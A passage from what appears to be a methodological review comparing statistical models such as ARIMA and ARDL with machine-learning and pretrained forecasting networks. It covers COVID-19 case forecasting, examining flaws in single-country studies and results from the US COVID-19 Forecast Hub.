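| Feed-forward neural network | 8.4% |
| Persistence, adjusted for season | 8.6% |
| Support vector regression | 8.9% |
| Regression tree | 10.3% |
| Nearest neighbours | 11.5% |
| LSTM network | 11.7% |

Of the eight statistical methods, all but persistence beat every machine-learning method. The researchers chose the preprocessing for the machine-learning methods based on the feed-forward network's errors on the test months. This should have helped the network, which makes the result more convincing. The gap was smaller over all 18 months, with a MASE of 0.89 for ARIMA, 0.93 for the Bayesian network and 1.05 for persistence.

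Makridakis and colleagues warned that longer series might favour machine learning, and none of their series had more than 144 monthly observations. In 2019 Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares tested this in *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*. They cut 90 series from many fields to 1,000 observations each and fitted five statistical and five machine-learning methods to the first 18. They then forecast the next observation, added its actual value to the training data and repeated the process until the end of each series. The statistical methods ranked higher on average with up to 144 observations, as in the earlier study, but the machine-learning methods overtook them with more data.

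The result was weaker at longer horizons. For forecasts of the next 18 values, the two groups, excluding persistence, became roughly equal as the series grew. ARIMA had the best average rank over all training lengths (4.77 out of 10), while the random forest came eighth (5.74). The study had no neural networks, and one of its five machine-learning methods was a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The finding that machine learning overtakes statistics therefore depends partly on how the researchers grouped the methods.

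### Competitions and pooled models

In M4, the fourth of Makridakis's M competitions, many teams forecast the same 100,000 series. *The M4 Competition* (2018) reports that none of the six pure machine-learning entries beat a simple combination of statistical forecasts, and only one beat seasonally adjusted persistence. But the winner was a hybrid of exponential smoothing and a recurrent neural network. *On the classification of ML and statistical forecasting methods* (Januschowski, Callot and colleagues, 2019) argues that the division between machine-learning and statistical methods is probably "tribal" and does not reflect fundamental differences between them.

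In the 2020 M5 competition, teams forecast daily sales at Walmart, with 30,490 series at the most detailed level. The winning entry averaged several boosted-tree models, each fitted to many series at once. A pooled model like this learns from all of those series, but uses a product's own lags to forecast its sales. A model fitted to a single series can learn only from that series' past.

Pooling data from many countries could improve epidemic forecasts considerably. Fifty countries with 300 days each provide 15,000 rows and many more turning points than one country. If the counts are rates per 100,000 people, pooling also raises the highest value a random forest can forecast, because another country may already have had a higher rate. However, the countries' waves are not fully independent examples, since the same variant often causes waves in many countries within a few weeks.

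A linear regression can also be pooled, by using least squares to fit it to the rows from all the countries at once. If a study compares a pooled forest with a separate ARDL model for each country, the forest's advantage may come from the additional data rather than the type of model. Adding a pooled regression to the comparison would separate the two explanations.

### Benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

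The findings of 2018 and 2019 are now largely out of date as a guide to the best methods. Pretrained networks such as TimesFM-3 take pooling much further. They learn from enormous collections of series and then forecast a new one without further training.

Chronos-2, a pretrained network from Amazon, was the leading model in the 2026 revision of *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks. The table shows how much selected models reduced error relative to a seasonal persistence forecast.

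| Model | Single-number forecasts | Forecasts as ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2, pretrained | 35.5% | 47.3% |
| Boosted trees (CatBoost), trained for each task | 23.7% | 23.0% |
| Neural network (TFT), trained for each task | 20.5% | 32.2% |
| Combination of statistical models | 16.4% | 20.7% |

Every pretrained model in the main results beat every model that wasn't pretrained on both measures. The order of the rest is less clear. For ranges, the boosted trees reduced the error slightly more on average than the statistical combination, but the combination won a larger share of its comparisons with other models (45.5% against 34.4%). *t0* (2026), which introduces another pretrained model, reports that TimesFM-3 had joined Chronos-2 at the top by September 2026.

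Six of the benchmark's 100 tasks use British COVID-19 data, but its main conclusions are about forecasting in general, and it calculates uncertainty in a way that suits them. It draws 1,000 random samples of the tasks, with replacement, and checks how often one model still beats another. A study of epidemics could resample countries or waves in the same way, whereas the Diebold-Mariano test treats days as the observations. If one model won in 20 of 30 independent countries, the evidence would be modest, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 10% of the time.

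Ebrahim and colleagues found more mixed results. They simulated series of 24 to 200 observations from nine known processes. TimesFM-3 had the lowest average error in 16 of the 36 scenarios, and a classical method did in the other 20. Compared with ARIMA alone, TimesFM-3 was significantly better in 11 scenarios and significantly worse in 9. They also tested both models on 101 American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, which were too recent to be in TimesFM-3's documented training data. ARIMA had a MASE of 0.54 and TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 0.61, but the difference was not significant.

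Pretraining seems to have changed which series lengths favour machine learning. When Ebrahim and colleagues gave the models only the last 24 months of 1,000 series from the M4 competition, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.05 and ARIMA 1.18. With the full histories, typically 281 months, the figures were 0.93 and 0.94. In 2019, machine learning needed long series to catch up, whereas here the network's lead was larger with the shortened histories. This makes sense because a pretrained network has already learned common patterns from other data. The result does not support using a small network trained from scratch on one country's cases.

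### A few hundred pandemic days on this scale

A daily series of 300 to 600 days is longer than any series in the 2018 study. At that length on the 2019 learning curve, machine learning was ahead when forecasting the next value, and the two groups were closer when forecasting 18 values. As weekly data, the same series would have only 43 to 86 observations, a length at which statistical methods did better. But daily and weekly counts cover the same waves, so the number of observations is a poor measure of how much a model can learn about turning points.

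Ebrahim and colleagues found that how often a pattern repeats in the data can matter more than having the right kind of model. With 24 months of data, or two yearly cycles, automatic ARIMA never selected a seasonal model, even when a seasonal ARIMA process had generated the series. Its error was 2.2 times that of repeating the value from a year earlier. With four or more cycles, it recovered the pattern and was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3. Epidemic waves are harder to learn than yearly cycles because they don't recur at fixed intervals and one country's series may contain only two or three.

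### What a single series is good for

One series can refute the claim that neural networks always forecast COVID-19 cases better than simple time-series models, but not the claim that they usually do. The Pakistani study of 2020 is a counterexample to the first claim, because a moving-average model had the smaller errors for confirmed cases.

A single series can also expose a failure, especially one with a known cause. A random forest trained on raw counts cannot forecast above the highest count in its training data, so it will make errors in any country where cases pass their record. Some unexplained failures are informative too. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated growth that levels off, as cumulative cases do at the end of a wave. On series that had already reached a plateau near 200, TimesFM-3's average forecast fell to 128 after 48 steps. They could not establish why, but the result gives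 anyone planning to use the model on cumulative counts a reason to check for a similar drop.

Finally, a single series can help a health department choose a forecasting model for its own city, which doesn't require knowing which method is best for epidemics in general. The department can run several models, compare their recent errors in a rolling-origin evaluation and use the most accurate one, or average their forecasts if the differences could be due to chance. A model that has done well recently may fail when the trend in cases reverses, so the department has to keep the other models running and repeat the comparison every week.

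## Results from comparisons on one or a few countries

Studies of one or a few countries disagree about the best method. Some rank a random forest first, some find persistence far more accurate than a random forest, and others favour boosted trees or a hybrid of ARIMA and a neural network. The largest differences in accuracy often arise mainly because one model received later data than another or had to forecast much further ahead, rather than because of the type of model.

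### Unequal information in one error table

Persistence clearly outperformed the other models in the newest of these studies. Satwani and Mishra (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of mathematical, machine learning, and hybrid modeling approaches*, forecast cases in India, the United States, Italy and Japan over the same 223 days, from 30 July 2022 to 9 March 2023. They compared persistence with a random forest, an epidemic model that moves people between susceptible, exposed, infectious and removed groups, and two hybrids of that model with machine learning. The table gives the RMSE in cases a day, and its last row shows the better of the two hybrids.

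| Model | India | United States | Italy | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 430 | 3,328 | 1,733 | 4,753 |
| Random forest | 6,142 | 34,355 | 8,480 | 98,502 |
| Epidemic model | 5,699 | 32,581 | 19,065 | 90,191 |
| Hybrid | 4,958 | 31,252 | 18,532 | 89,435 |

Diebold-Mariano tests favoured persistence over every rival in every country, with p-values below 0.001.

However, persistence used data that no forecaster could have had. Satwani and Mishra replaced each count with a centred seven-day average and scored all the models on those averages. If $z_t$ is the average for day $t$, persistence forecasts it with $z_{t-1}$, which includes counts up to day $t+2$. The two averages share six of their seven counts, so the error is only

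$$z_t - z_{t-1} = \frac{y_{t+3} - y_{t-4}}{7}$$

If the daily count rises from 1,000 to 1,100 over that week, the persistence forecast is off by 14 cases. The forest's latest case input was the average from seven days earlier, which ends with the count for day $t-4$. The forest therefore lacked six daily counts that persistence used. A fairer baseline would have repeated that seven-day-old average.

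The forest's training data also ended early, in about mid-December 2021, because Satwani and Mishra fitted it to roughly the first three quarters of the days before the test period and used the rest only to estimate its uncertainty. Japan's largest wave came in July and August 2022, and a forest trained on earlier, lower counts could not forecast it. The forest's predicted peak for Japan was 184 days from the real one.

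The epidemic model had the hardest task because its transmission rate was fixed from 29 July 2022 and it received no later case data, so by the end it was forecasting 223 days ahead. It forecast practically no cases for India, where its MAPE was 100.00%. The hybrid in the table, which used machine learning to correct the epidemic model's errors, reduced the Indian RMSE by 13% but raised the mean absolute error from 3,122 to 4,377. The results are good evidence that none of these models predicted new waves months ahead, but they don't show that persistence would beat a forest given equally recent data.

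ARIMA was probably at a disadvantage in a study of Kenya. *Statistical, machine learning, and deep learning models for COVID-19 forecasting in Kenya* (Kiarie, Mwalili and colleagues, 2025) used 499 daily values from 15 April 2020 to 26 August 2021 and tested the models on the last 20%, without a baseline. For total cases, the MAPE was 0.27% for the random forest, between 1.5% and 2.5% for the three recurrent networks, 26.5% for support vector regression and 82.0% for ARIMA.

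The random forest and neural networks forecast one day ahead from the true values of the previous 30 days. Kiarie and colleagues do not explain how they produced the ARIMA forecasts. Their ARIMA model predicted daily changes from four lags, so with new data each day it would have started each forecast from the previous day's value. An 82% error would then be very unlikely on a series that the networks predicted to within 3%. More likely, the model forecast all of the roughly 100 test days at once, without new data. If so, the gap in accuracy mostly reflects the difference in forecast horizon, even though Diebold-Mariano tests found it significant.

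The forest also came first for severe cases, critical cases and deaths, but these are not three independent confirmations. The mean, standard deviation and maximum of total cases are all 2.10 times those of severe cases, and those of critical cases are all 2.50 times those of deaths. The forest's MAPE is identical within each pair. The lowest value for total cases is 146.05, so the values are not plain counts.

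The data are a useful test of how support vector regression responds to scale, because all four series have nearly the same shape and Kiarie and colleagues used the same settings for each.

| Series | Highest value | MAPE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cases | 21,393 | 26.5% | −0.66 |
| Severe cases | 10,187 | 17.5% | −0.16 |
| Critical cases | 3,571 | 6.8% | 0.60 |
| Deaths | 1,428 | 2.6% | 0.91 |

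With a penalty parameter of 10 and about 370 training rows, support vector regression can only produce forecasts within about 1,850 of a constant. This range is far too narrow for total cases but does not restrict the forecasts of deaths. The kernel width, about 700 in the units of the data, is also narrow for total cases and wide for deaths. On deaths, support vector regression had a lower MAPE than the LSTM network (2.6% against 4.0%). Rescaling total cases before fitting might have improved its ranking on that series too.

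### Close contests between ARIMA and LSTM networks

ARIMA looks much better in a Malaysian study, although its authors conclude otherwise. Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid ARIMA-LSTM for COVID-19 forecasting*, used daily data from 4 January to 18 September 2021 and kept the last 39 days for testing. There was no persistence baseline. The hybrid is an ARIMA model with an LSTM network trained to predict its errors. These are the RMSEs:

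| Series | ARIMA | LSTM | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | 1,602.8 | 1,831.0 | 1,581.6 |
| Recoveries | 1,993.6 | 2,877.6 | 1,993.3 |
| Deaths | 60.1 | 155.9 | 59.4 |

Mahmud and colleagues write that ARIMA captured the trends poorly and that the LSTM was more accurate, but ARIMA had the lower error on all three series. They tried several ARIMA orders for each series and kept the one with the lowest errors. The errors quoted for the chosen orders match those in the final comparison, so the test days seem to have influenced the choice, and this may have given ARIMA an advantage. The order chosen for new cases differences the series four times, which is unusual and makes long forecasts very unstable.

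In New Zealand, the best-scoring model depended on how much past data the models used. Baker, Ziran and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling for Pandemic Forecasting*, compared ARIMA, an LSTM network and Prophet, a Facebook forecasting tool that adds together trend and seasonal curves. They combined R-squared, MAPE and a scaled RMSE into one score, where lower is better. The four longest data sets all ended on the same day, and the models were tested on the same last four weeks in each.

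| Data used | ARIMA | LSTM | Prophet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20 weeks | 0.730 | 0.553 | 7.466 |
| Last 30 weeks | 0.731 | 0.933 | 7.926 |
| Last 40 weeks | 0.731 | 0.677 | 7.859 |
| All data | 0.732 | 0.864 | 1.943 |

ARIMA's score barely changed, while the LSTM's rose and fell with no clear relation to the amount of data. Baker and colleagues do not mention repeated runs, so the network's random starting weights could explain part of the LSTM's variation.

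The ranking also varied between countries. With all the data, ARIMA came first in Australia, New Zealand and the United States, Prophet in China and Germany, and the LSTM in Japan. Baker and colleagues rank Prophet second on average, with a score of 0.960, but that average covers only Australia, China and Germany. Over all six countries, Prophet averages 2.205, which puts it last, behind ARIMA (0.856) and the LSTM (0.984). They conclude that the LSTM was the most accurate in most cases, but with all the data it beat ARIMA only in Japan.

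### Small gains from hybrids and weighted averages

The Malaysian hybrid's RMSE was lower than ARIMA's by 1.3% for new cases, 0.01% for recoveries and 1.1% for deaths. For deaths, however, ARIMA had a lower mean absolute error (43.6 against 45.1) and MAPE. The study's only significant Diebold-Mariano result favoured the hybrid over ARIMA for deaths (statistic 3.11, p = 0.021). That p-value matches a t-distribution with six degrees of freedom, so the test probably covered only the seven days from 12 to 18 September.

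During that week, ARIMA forecast about 225 deaths every day, while reported deaths ranged from about 292 to 592. The forecast was too low by 367 on one day and by 238 on another. Those two errors alone would give an RMSE of 70 over the 39 test days, which is more than the 60.1 in the table. The table and that week's forecasts must therefore come from different runs. Perhaps the table used one-day forecasts and the week came from a single seven-day forecast.

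An Ontario study, *Machine Learning and ARIMA Model Averaging for Adaptive Public Health Forecasting* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2025), has a stronger design because it moved the forecast origin forward. It used 190 weekly counts from January 2020 to October 2023 and forecast one to six weeks ahead. It compared ARIMA, a random forest and XGBoost (a program for boosted trees), then combined the three in a weighted average.

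Each model was refitted one, two, three and four weeks after selected peaks and troughs to see how quickly it adapted. ARIMA's error fell fastest as new weeks of data arrived, but at longer horizons its error grew more steeply than that of the two tree methods. This is plausible because a linear model extends the latest trend, which helps more just after a turn than six weeks later. Tree forecasts stay within the range of past outcomes.

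Zou and colleagues found that the weighted average had the lowest error at every horizon. The size of the improvement is unclear because they present the results only in graphs, using a MAPE rescaled from 0 for the best result in each period to 1 for the worst. They did not compare the models with a persistence baseline, and they picked the turning points after the fact.

Zou and colleagues chose the weights for their average of the models separately for each horizon, to minimise squared percentage errors on rolling forecasts. They do not make clear whether they scored the average on different weeks. If they used the same weeks, the average could not have done worse than the best single model on that measure, because the weights could have been set to use that model alone. They plan to compare the weighted average with a simple average, which needs no fitted weights and would be a good check.

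They also tested whether old data helped with a two-week forecast at the end of the series. Both ARIMA and XGBoost did best when trained only on data since March 2022, and adding older data hurt XGBoost more than ARIMA. This fits the idea that changes in testing and transmission make data from old waves misleading, but a single two-week forecast is very little evidence.

### Linear regressions on ten lags

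Simple linear models did surprisingly well in a study designed to test a neural network. In *BeCaked*, Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2022) combined an LSTM-based network with an epidemic model, trained it on data up to the end of June 2020, and tested it on July, for the world and six countries. They compared it with several models, including ridge and lasso, which are linear regressions that penalize large coefficients. Both used ten lags, which makes them AR models.

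In forecasts of active cases worldwide up to 31 days ahead, BeCaked had an R-squared of 0.981, compared with 0.923 for lasso and 0.393 for ridge. All the other methods, including support vector regression, a random forest, boosted trees and ARIMA, had a negative R-squared. Nguyen and colleagues call ridge and lasso the only other methods with acceptable results. They also made 18 comparisons across the six countries, at horizons of 1, 7 and 15 days. BeCaked had the highest R-squared in ten, and ridge or lasso did in the other eight.

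BeCaked's lead depends partly on the number of lags, which Nguyen and colleagues chose using the test data. They tried 7, 10 and 14 lags on data from July 2020 and kept 10. BeCaked's R-squared for active cases worldwide was 0.897 with 7 lags and 0.878 with 14, both lower than lasso's. Nguyen and colleagues also gave the competing models 10 lags, without checking which number worked best for them.

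The poor result for ARIMA is weak evidence about ARIMA in general, because Nguyen and colleagues fixed the model at one lag with no differencing and no past errors, and such a model cannot continue a trend. Its results are almost identical to those of a single decision tree, with a MAPE of 38.969% for both on active cases worldwide. The tree could not forecast above the highest count in its training data, so it kept forecasting roughly the last count. An AR model with a coefficient close to 1 does the same. Both were in effect persistence forecasts, so the study includes a persistence baseline, although it doesn't label it as one. BeCaked, ridge and lasso all beat this baseline easily.

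R-squared is more reliable than MAPE here, because some of the MAPEs for individual countries look wrong. For one-day forecasts in the United States, ridge and BeCaked have nearly the same R-squared (0.9965 and 0.9969), but BeCaked's MAPE is 138 times higher. Forecasts with almost equal squared errors over one month cannot differ that much in their average absolute error. Positive and negative errors may have cancelled out in the calculation.

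None of these COVID-19 studies tests an ARDL model that uses a second series. Oukhouya, Angour and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of ARDL, LSTM, and XGBoost Models*, compare ARDL directly with machine learning, but they forecast the Moroccan stock index and use daily new COVID-19 cases as an input. An ARDL model with trend and seasonal terms had a MAPE of 26.7%, compared with 30.5% for an LSTM and 32.0% for XGBoost. All three errors are large for a national share index, which rarely moves by a quarter within a few weeks. Share prices also do not grow by contagion, so the ranking may not carry over to case counts. Oukhouya and colleagues list ARDL among the machine-learning algorithms in their hypothesis, so a reader relying on that label would count ARDL's lower error as a result in favor of machine learning.

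### Fit reported as forecast accuracy

Some published errors measure how well a model fits data it has already seen. *Comparison of ARIMA, ETS, NNAR, TBATS and hybrid models* (Perone, 2021) studied the number of COVID-19 patients in Italian hospitals, using 236 daily values from 21 February to 13 October 2020. The four single methods were ARIMA, exponential smoothing, a neural network on lagged values, and TBATS, a form of exponential smoothing for complex seasonal patterns. The study also averaged them in all 11 possible combinations.

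For patients outside intensive care, the neural network had the lowest mean absolute error of the single methods (111 patients, against 116 for ARIMA), and averaging it with TBATS reduced the error to 105. But Perone appears to have calculated these errors on the same days used to fit the models. Perone compares the real forecasts, which cover the 30 days after 13 October, with the actual numbers only in graphs.

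For intensive care, the neural network again had the best fit of the single methods, but it was one of the worse forecasters. It forecast 1,985 patients for 12 November, while its average with ARIMA forecast 3,270. Perone found that the average followed the real numbers quite well, whereas the network's forecasts had a different trend.

Perone reports mean absolute scaled errors (MASE) of about 0.06 for patients outside intensive care and concludes that every model did much better than a no-change forecast. Dividing the mean absolute errors by the MASEs gives an average benchmark error of about 1,840 patients, which is far too large for a typical one-day change. The benchmark probably repeated the value from a week earlier, as some software does by default for data with a weekly cycle. Repeating the previous day's value would have been a much stronger benchmark.

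Chumachenko and colleagues report errors for Germany, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine that are too small to be real forecast errors. They tested a random forest, nearest neighbours and boosted trees on cumulative cases over 3 to 30 days, but did not include a linear model or a baseline. Boosted trees had the lowest error in every country except Japan, where nearest neighbours did best, and the random forest always had the highest. For Germany over 30 days, the average percentage errors were 0.03% for boosted trees, 0.47% for nearest neighbours and 2.39% for the random forest.

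The boosted trees' average error over those 30 days was 1,598 cases. The percentage and absolute errors together imply that Germany's cumulative total rose by at least 900,000 during the period. Boosted trees trained only on earlier totals would have stayed close to the starting level and ended about 900,000 cases too low. Their average error would have been 30,000 cases even if they had been perfect on the other 29 days. The forest's error also fell as the horizon lengthened, from 5.17% over 3 days to 2.39% over 30, although forecasting further ahead should be harder.

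Chumachenko and colleagues do not describe how they split the data or which lags they used. The most likely explanation for their results is that the models were fitted to some of the test days or received later counts as inputs. In either case, the ranking shows which method most closely reproduces a known curve, which boosted trees do very well.

Ribeiro and colleagues also forecast cumulative counts in a 2020 Brazilian study. According to Perone's review, support vector regression and stacking, which trains one model to combine the forecasts of others, did best among six methods that included ARIMA, ridge and a random forest. All six had low percentage errors, as one would expect when forecasting cumulative totals.

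### Study designs and winners

| Study | Place and test period | Horizon | Persistence reported | Lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satwani and Mishra | India, United States, Italy, Japan; July 2022 – March 2023 | 1 to 223 days, depending on the model | Yes | Persistence |
| Kiarie and colleagues | Kenya; last 20% of days to August 2021 | 1 day; unclear for ARIMA | No | Random forest |
| Zou and colleagues | Ontario; rolling origins, 2020–2023 | 1 to 6 weeks | No | Weighted average |
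| Mahmud and colleagues | Malaysia; August – September 2021 | Unclear; one 7-day forecast | No | Hybrid, narrowly |
| Baker and colleagues | New Zealand and five other countries; last 1 to 4 weeks | Up to 4 weeks | No | Varies |
| Nguyen and colleagues | World and six countries; July 2020 | 1 to 31 days | Not by name | BeCaked, ridge or lasso |
| Perone | Italy; fitted days, February – October 2020 | Fit, then 30 days | Only through MASE | Hybrids |
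| Chumachenko and colleagues | Germany, Japan, South Korea, Ukraine; dates unclear | 3 to 30 days | No | Boosted trees; nearest neighbours in Japan |

The data in these eight studies differ too much to show that a design choice causes a method to win, but some patterns are worth checking in other studies. ARIMA's rank seems to depend heavily on how carefully researchers applied it. It did very badly when they fixed it at one lag or, apparently, gave it no new data during the test. When they selected its order, it beat the LSTM in Malaysia and in most of the countries that Baker and colleagues studied.

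The tree methods did best when forecasting Kenya's smooth series one day ahead, and they held up better than ARIMA at longer horizons in Ontario. They failed on totals that kept rising and in a wave larger than any in their training data, as expected of methods that cannot forecast values above the highest they were trained on.

Hybrids and averages ranked first in the Italian, Malaysian and Ontario studies. However, the Italian errors measure fit rather than forecast accuracy, the Malaysian gains were about 1% or less, and the Ontario weights may have been fitted to the same weeks used for scoring. Satwani and Mishra fitted their two hybrids only to data from before the test period. One hybrid barely changed the epidemic model's RMSE, and the other reduced it by 1% to 13%.

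## Results from many places, using data as first published

McDonald and colleagues tested a distributed lag model in 306 regions of the United States, using the data as they stood on each forecast date. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub was even stricter because teams had to submit their forecasts before the outcomes occurred.

### A distributed lag model for 306 regions

McDonald and colleagues used an ARDL model to forecast quantiles of the case rate. For region $\ell$ on day $t$, the forecast for $a$ days ahead is

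$$Q_\tau(y_{\ell,t+a}) = c + \phi_0 y_{\ell,t} + \phi_1 y_{\ell,t-7} + \phi_2 y_{\ell,t-14} + \beta_0 x_{\ell,t} + \beta_1 x_{\ell,t-7} + \beta_2 x_{\ell,t-14}$$

where $Q_\tau$ is the value that the case rate should stay below with probability $\tau$, $y$ is the average daily number of reported cases per 100,000 people over the latest seven days, and $x$ is an outside indicator. The researchers compared a plain AR model with versions that added one of five indicators. Three came from medical insurance claims, one from a Facebook survey that asked people whether they knew anyone ill nearby, and one from Google searches about loss of smell or taste.

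Because the model uses values a week apart, it can continue a trend. Suppose $\phi_0$ is 1.5, $\phi_1$ is −0.5 and the other coefficients are zero. If a region's rate has risen from 12 to 15 in a week, the forecast is 1.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 12 = 16.5, which is the latest rate plus half of the past week's rise.

The forecasts are direct, so each forecast date requires 105 regressions, one for each combination of horizon (7 to 21 days) and quantile (seven in all). Each regression pools the latest 21 days of data from all 306 regions, giving 306 × 21 = 6,426 rows. The AR model has four coefficients, and a model with an indicator has seven. The rows overlap heavily because 21 days contain only three separate weeks, but the short window lets the coefficients change as the epidemic does.

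Fitting a quantile requires an asymmetric loss, which for the 90% quantile penalises a forecast that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount. Summed over the seven quantiles, this loss equals the weighted interval score (WIS) that McDonald and colleagues used to judge the forecasts. Models fitted this way were therefore trained on the measure used to judge them, an advantage that a model trained to minimise squared errors would not have had.

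They tested the models on every day from 9 June to 31 December 2020. The plain AR model was competitive with many of the top case models at the Forecast Hub, although they had deliberately left lag selection, outlier correction, holiday adjustments and nonlinear terms out of it. They made this comparison after the fact, which is weaker evidence than forecasts submitted in real time, but such a simple model leaves little room for tuning with hindsight.

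The best of their models had a WIS only about 20% lower than a persistence forecast's, and about 10% lower at the longest horizons. Two of the claims indicators helped most at short horizons, and the survey helped most at long ones. To test whether any extra input would have helped as much, McDonald and colleagues replaced each indicator with random draws from its own history, and the improvement essentially disappeared. The gains were less clear for whole states, where case rates are less noisy and the AR model was harder to improve on.

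Google searches were the only indicator that helped during upswings, but this result may overstate how much they could have helped forecasters in 2020. Google did not publish the search data until September 2020, and for the rest of the year the data arrived at least a week late. McDonald and colleagues treated the data as immediately available because the delay was not inherent to search data.

They repeated the whole study with final data to see how much revisions matter. Scores improved by up to 10%, which is half the best model's gain over persistence. The ranking also changed. With final data, adding the share of doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms in one claims database clearly improved on the AR model. With the data available at the time, it added almost nothing, because the early figures were unreliable. A similar indicator from another database, which also looked worth using with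 final data, lost less of its benefit.

The study didn't test a random forest or neural network, so it can't show whether either would have forecast better. But its four-coefficient regression performed about as well as many of the models in official use, which makes it a strong baseline for judging machine-learning models.

### Forecasts submitted before the outcomes

The Forecast Hub's results satisfy the second and third premises of the argument from an error table because teams submitted their forecasts in advance. Lopez and colleagues evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of cases one to four weeks ahead, which 24 teams made between July 2020 and December 2021.

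There is less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because about 97% of them were for counties, and all the counties went through the same few national waves. Still, a model that did well only in one unusual state could not have ranked first.

For states and territories, seven of 22 teams' models had a better WIS than the Hub's persistence baseline, and 11 did for the country as a whole. The abstract states that "most" case forecasts beat the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with these counts or with the discussion section, which states that few did. Relative to the baseline, most models did worse for small counties than for large ones, although local forecasts would be the most useful for local decisions.

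The forecast ranges were far too narrow. No model's 50% intervals contained more than 36% of outcomes at any geographical level. During the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, the 95% intervals contained less than 50% of outcomes. After repeated failures of this kind, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In its last set, the outcomes for most locations fell outside the 95% intervals, even one week ahead.

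Narrow ranges help explain how persistence could beat models that predicted growth. Suppose weekly cases double from 1,000 to 2,000. A model that predicts growth gives a 95% interval of 1,300 to 1,500, while the persistence baseline gives 400 to 1,600. The interval score starts with the interval's width and, at the 95% level, adds 40 points for each case by which the interval misses the outcome. The model scores 200 + 40 × 500 = 20,200 and the baseline scores 1,200 + 40 × 400 = 17,200. Lower scores are better, so the baseline wins even though it predicted no change. Lopez and colleagues found that the baseline beat most teams in rising and falling phases only because its ranges were wider.

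Forecasts also lagged behind turning points. Confident forecasts of an increase were most common at peaks, when the rise was already ending. This would be expected of models that extend the latest trend, whether by regression or with a neural network.

Revisions probably did not cause these failures. When Lopez and colleagues excluded the weeks whose counts had later changed, the results were essentially the same. Forecasts of deaths did better than forecasts of cases, partly because reported cases give an early warning of deaths and routine surveillance has no equally clear early sign of cases.

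### Six models that beat persistence at both levels

Six models beat the baseline both for states and for the whole country. The table describes them mainly from summaries collected by Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues (2024) in *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models*.

| Model | How it forecast |
|---|---|
| LNQ-ens1 | Two boosted-tree models and a neural network, weighted by hand |
| COVIDhub-4_week_ensemble | Median of the forecasts that teams submitted |
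| USC-SI_kJalpha | Epidemic model with parameters from fast linear regressions and ranges from a random forest |
| LANL-GrowthRate | Statistical model of the growth in infections |
| Microsoft-DeepSTIA | Neural network combined with an epidemic model across regions |
| CU-select | Epidemic model under the scenario that the team found most plausible each week |

These models have little in common. Several combine methods that a comparison of machine learning with statistics would put on opposite sides.

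LNQ-ens1 had the best results on most measures and was the only model whose 95% intervals covered at least 90% of outcomes for the nation, states and counties. All three of its components were machine-learning models, but the team chose the weights by hand each week, based on the previous week's performance, and also drew on other models and data sets. LNQ-ens1 looks like the best evidence in the Hub for machine learning, though Lopez and colleagues could not tell whether its success came from a component, a data set, the weighting or something else.

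LNQ-ens1 also submitted forecasts for only about two-thirds of the period and stopped in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Lopez and colleagues adjusted for missing weeks by comparing each pair of models on the forecasts they had in common. This prevents a model from gaining because it skipped weeks in which all models had large errors, but it cannot show how the model would have done in those weeks. For example, if LNQ-ens1 had a WIS 20% below the baseline's until June and would have been 20% above it during Delta and Omicron, the adjusted result would still be 20% below.

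CU-select's score also depends partly on human judgment. Columbia University's team ran an epidemic model under several assumptions about future restrictions and chose one each week.

The models also had different inputs. Of the 26 that Lopez and colleagues evaluated, seven used hospital data, seven used data on people's movements and 12 used demographic data. The Hub encouraged this variety because it aimed to provide useful forecasts for the pandemic response. Its rankings therefore compare whole forecasting operations, and almost no two of these meet the first premise, that inputs and tuning are comparable.

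### Averages for classes of model

Chharia and colleagues tried to compare types of model. They sorted the Hub's models into epidemiological, machine-learning, ensemble, hybrid and other groups, and calculated the MAPE of their four-week forecasts. About two-thirds of the models failed to beat a persistence baseline, and a third failed to beat a second baseline, a straight line through the latest two weeks. The two-thirds figure agrees well with Lopez and colleagues' state-level count, although the two studies used different error measures.

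The best model changed with every wave, as did the difficulty of beating the baselines.

| Period | MAPE of persistence | Models that beat both baselines | Lowest MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| July – August 2020 | 31% | 4 | Columbia_UNC-SurvCon, 14% |
| September 2020 – mid-February 2021 | 37% | 13 | IQVIA_ACOE-STAN, 5% |
| Mid-February – July 2021 | 74% | 32 | USC-SI_kJalpha, 32% |
| July 2021 – January 2022 | 47% | 17 | LANL-GrowthRate, 28% |

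The 32 successes in the third period are probably due in part to the use of MAPE. Cases fell steeply that spring, and if cases halve in four weeks, a persistence forecast is 100% too high. Any model that predicted a fall would easily have beaten it.

The 5% error of IQVIA_ACOE-STAN, a machine-learning model, can also be explained by the dates it covered. As Chharia and colleagues note, its forecasts covered a short stretch in which cases did not change direction, and they ended after the second wave. Chharia and colleagues required forecasts for only a quarter of the dates in a period, whereas Lopez and colleagues required half of all weeks.

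Over the whole period, ensembles did significantly better than the other types of model but not significantly better than the baselines. Chharia and colleagues conclude that no modelling technique is inherently superior. Their evidence fits that conclusion, but the class averages are a poor test of it because it is often unclear which class a model belongs to. LNQ-ens1, which Lopez and colleagues found most accurate, is classed as an ensemble and so is left out of the machine-learning group. The table of ensembles also includes the Hub's persistence baseline. A regression by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco on mobility, weather and past infection growth is classed as a hybrid, although it is close to an ARDL model, and an ARIMA model is in the "other" group.

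A single bad model can also dominate an average. In the third period, the hybrids had an average MAPE of 1,421%, although four of them beat both baselines and so had errors below 74%. For the fourth period, Chharia and colleagues report average errors of 92% for epidemiological models and 44% for machine learning, which they describe as averages of the successful models, those that beat the baselines. But every model that beat the baselines had an error below 48%, so the average for such models could not be 92%. The figures probably include every model in each class.

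### Influenza forecasts and pretrained networks

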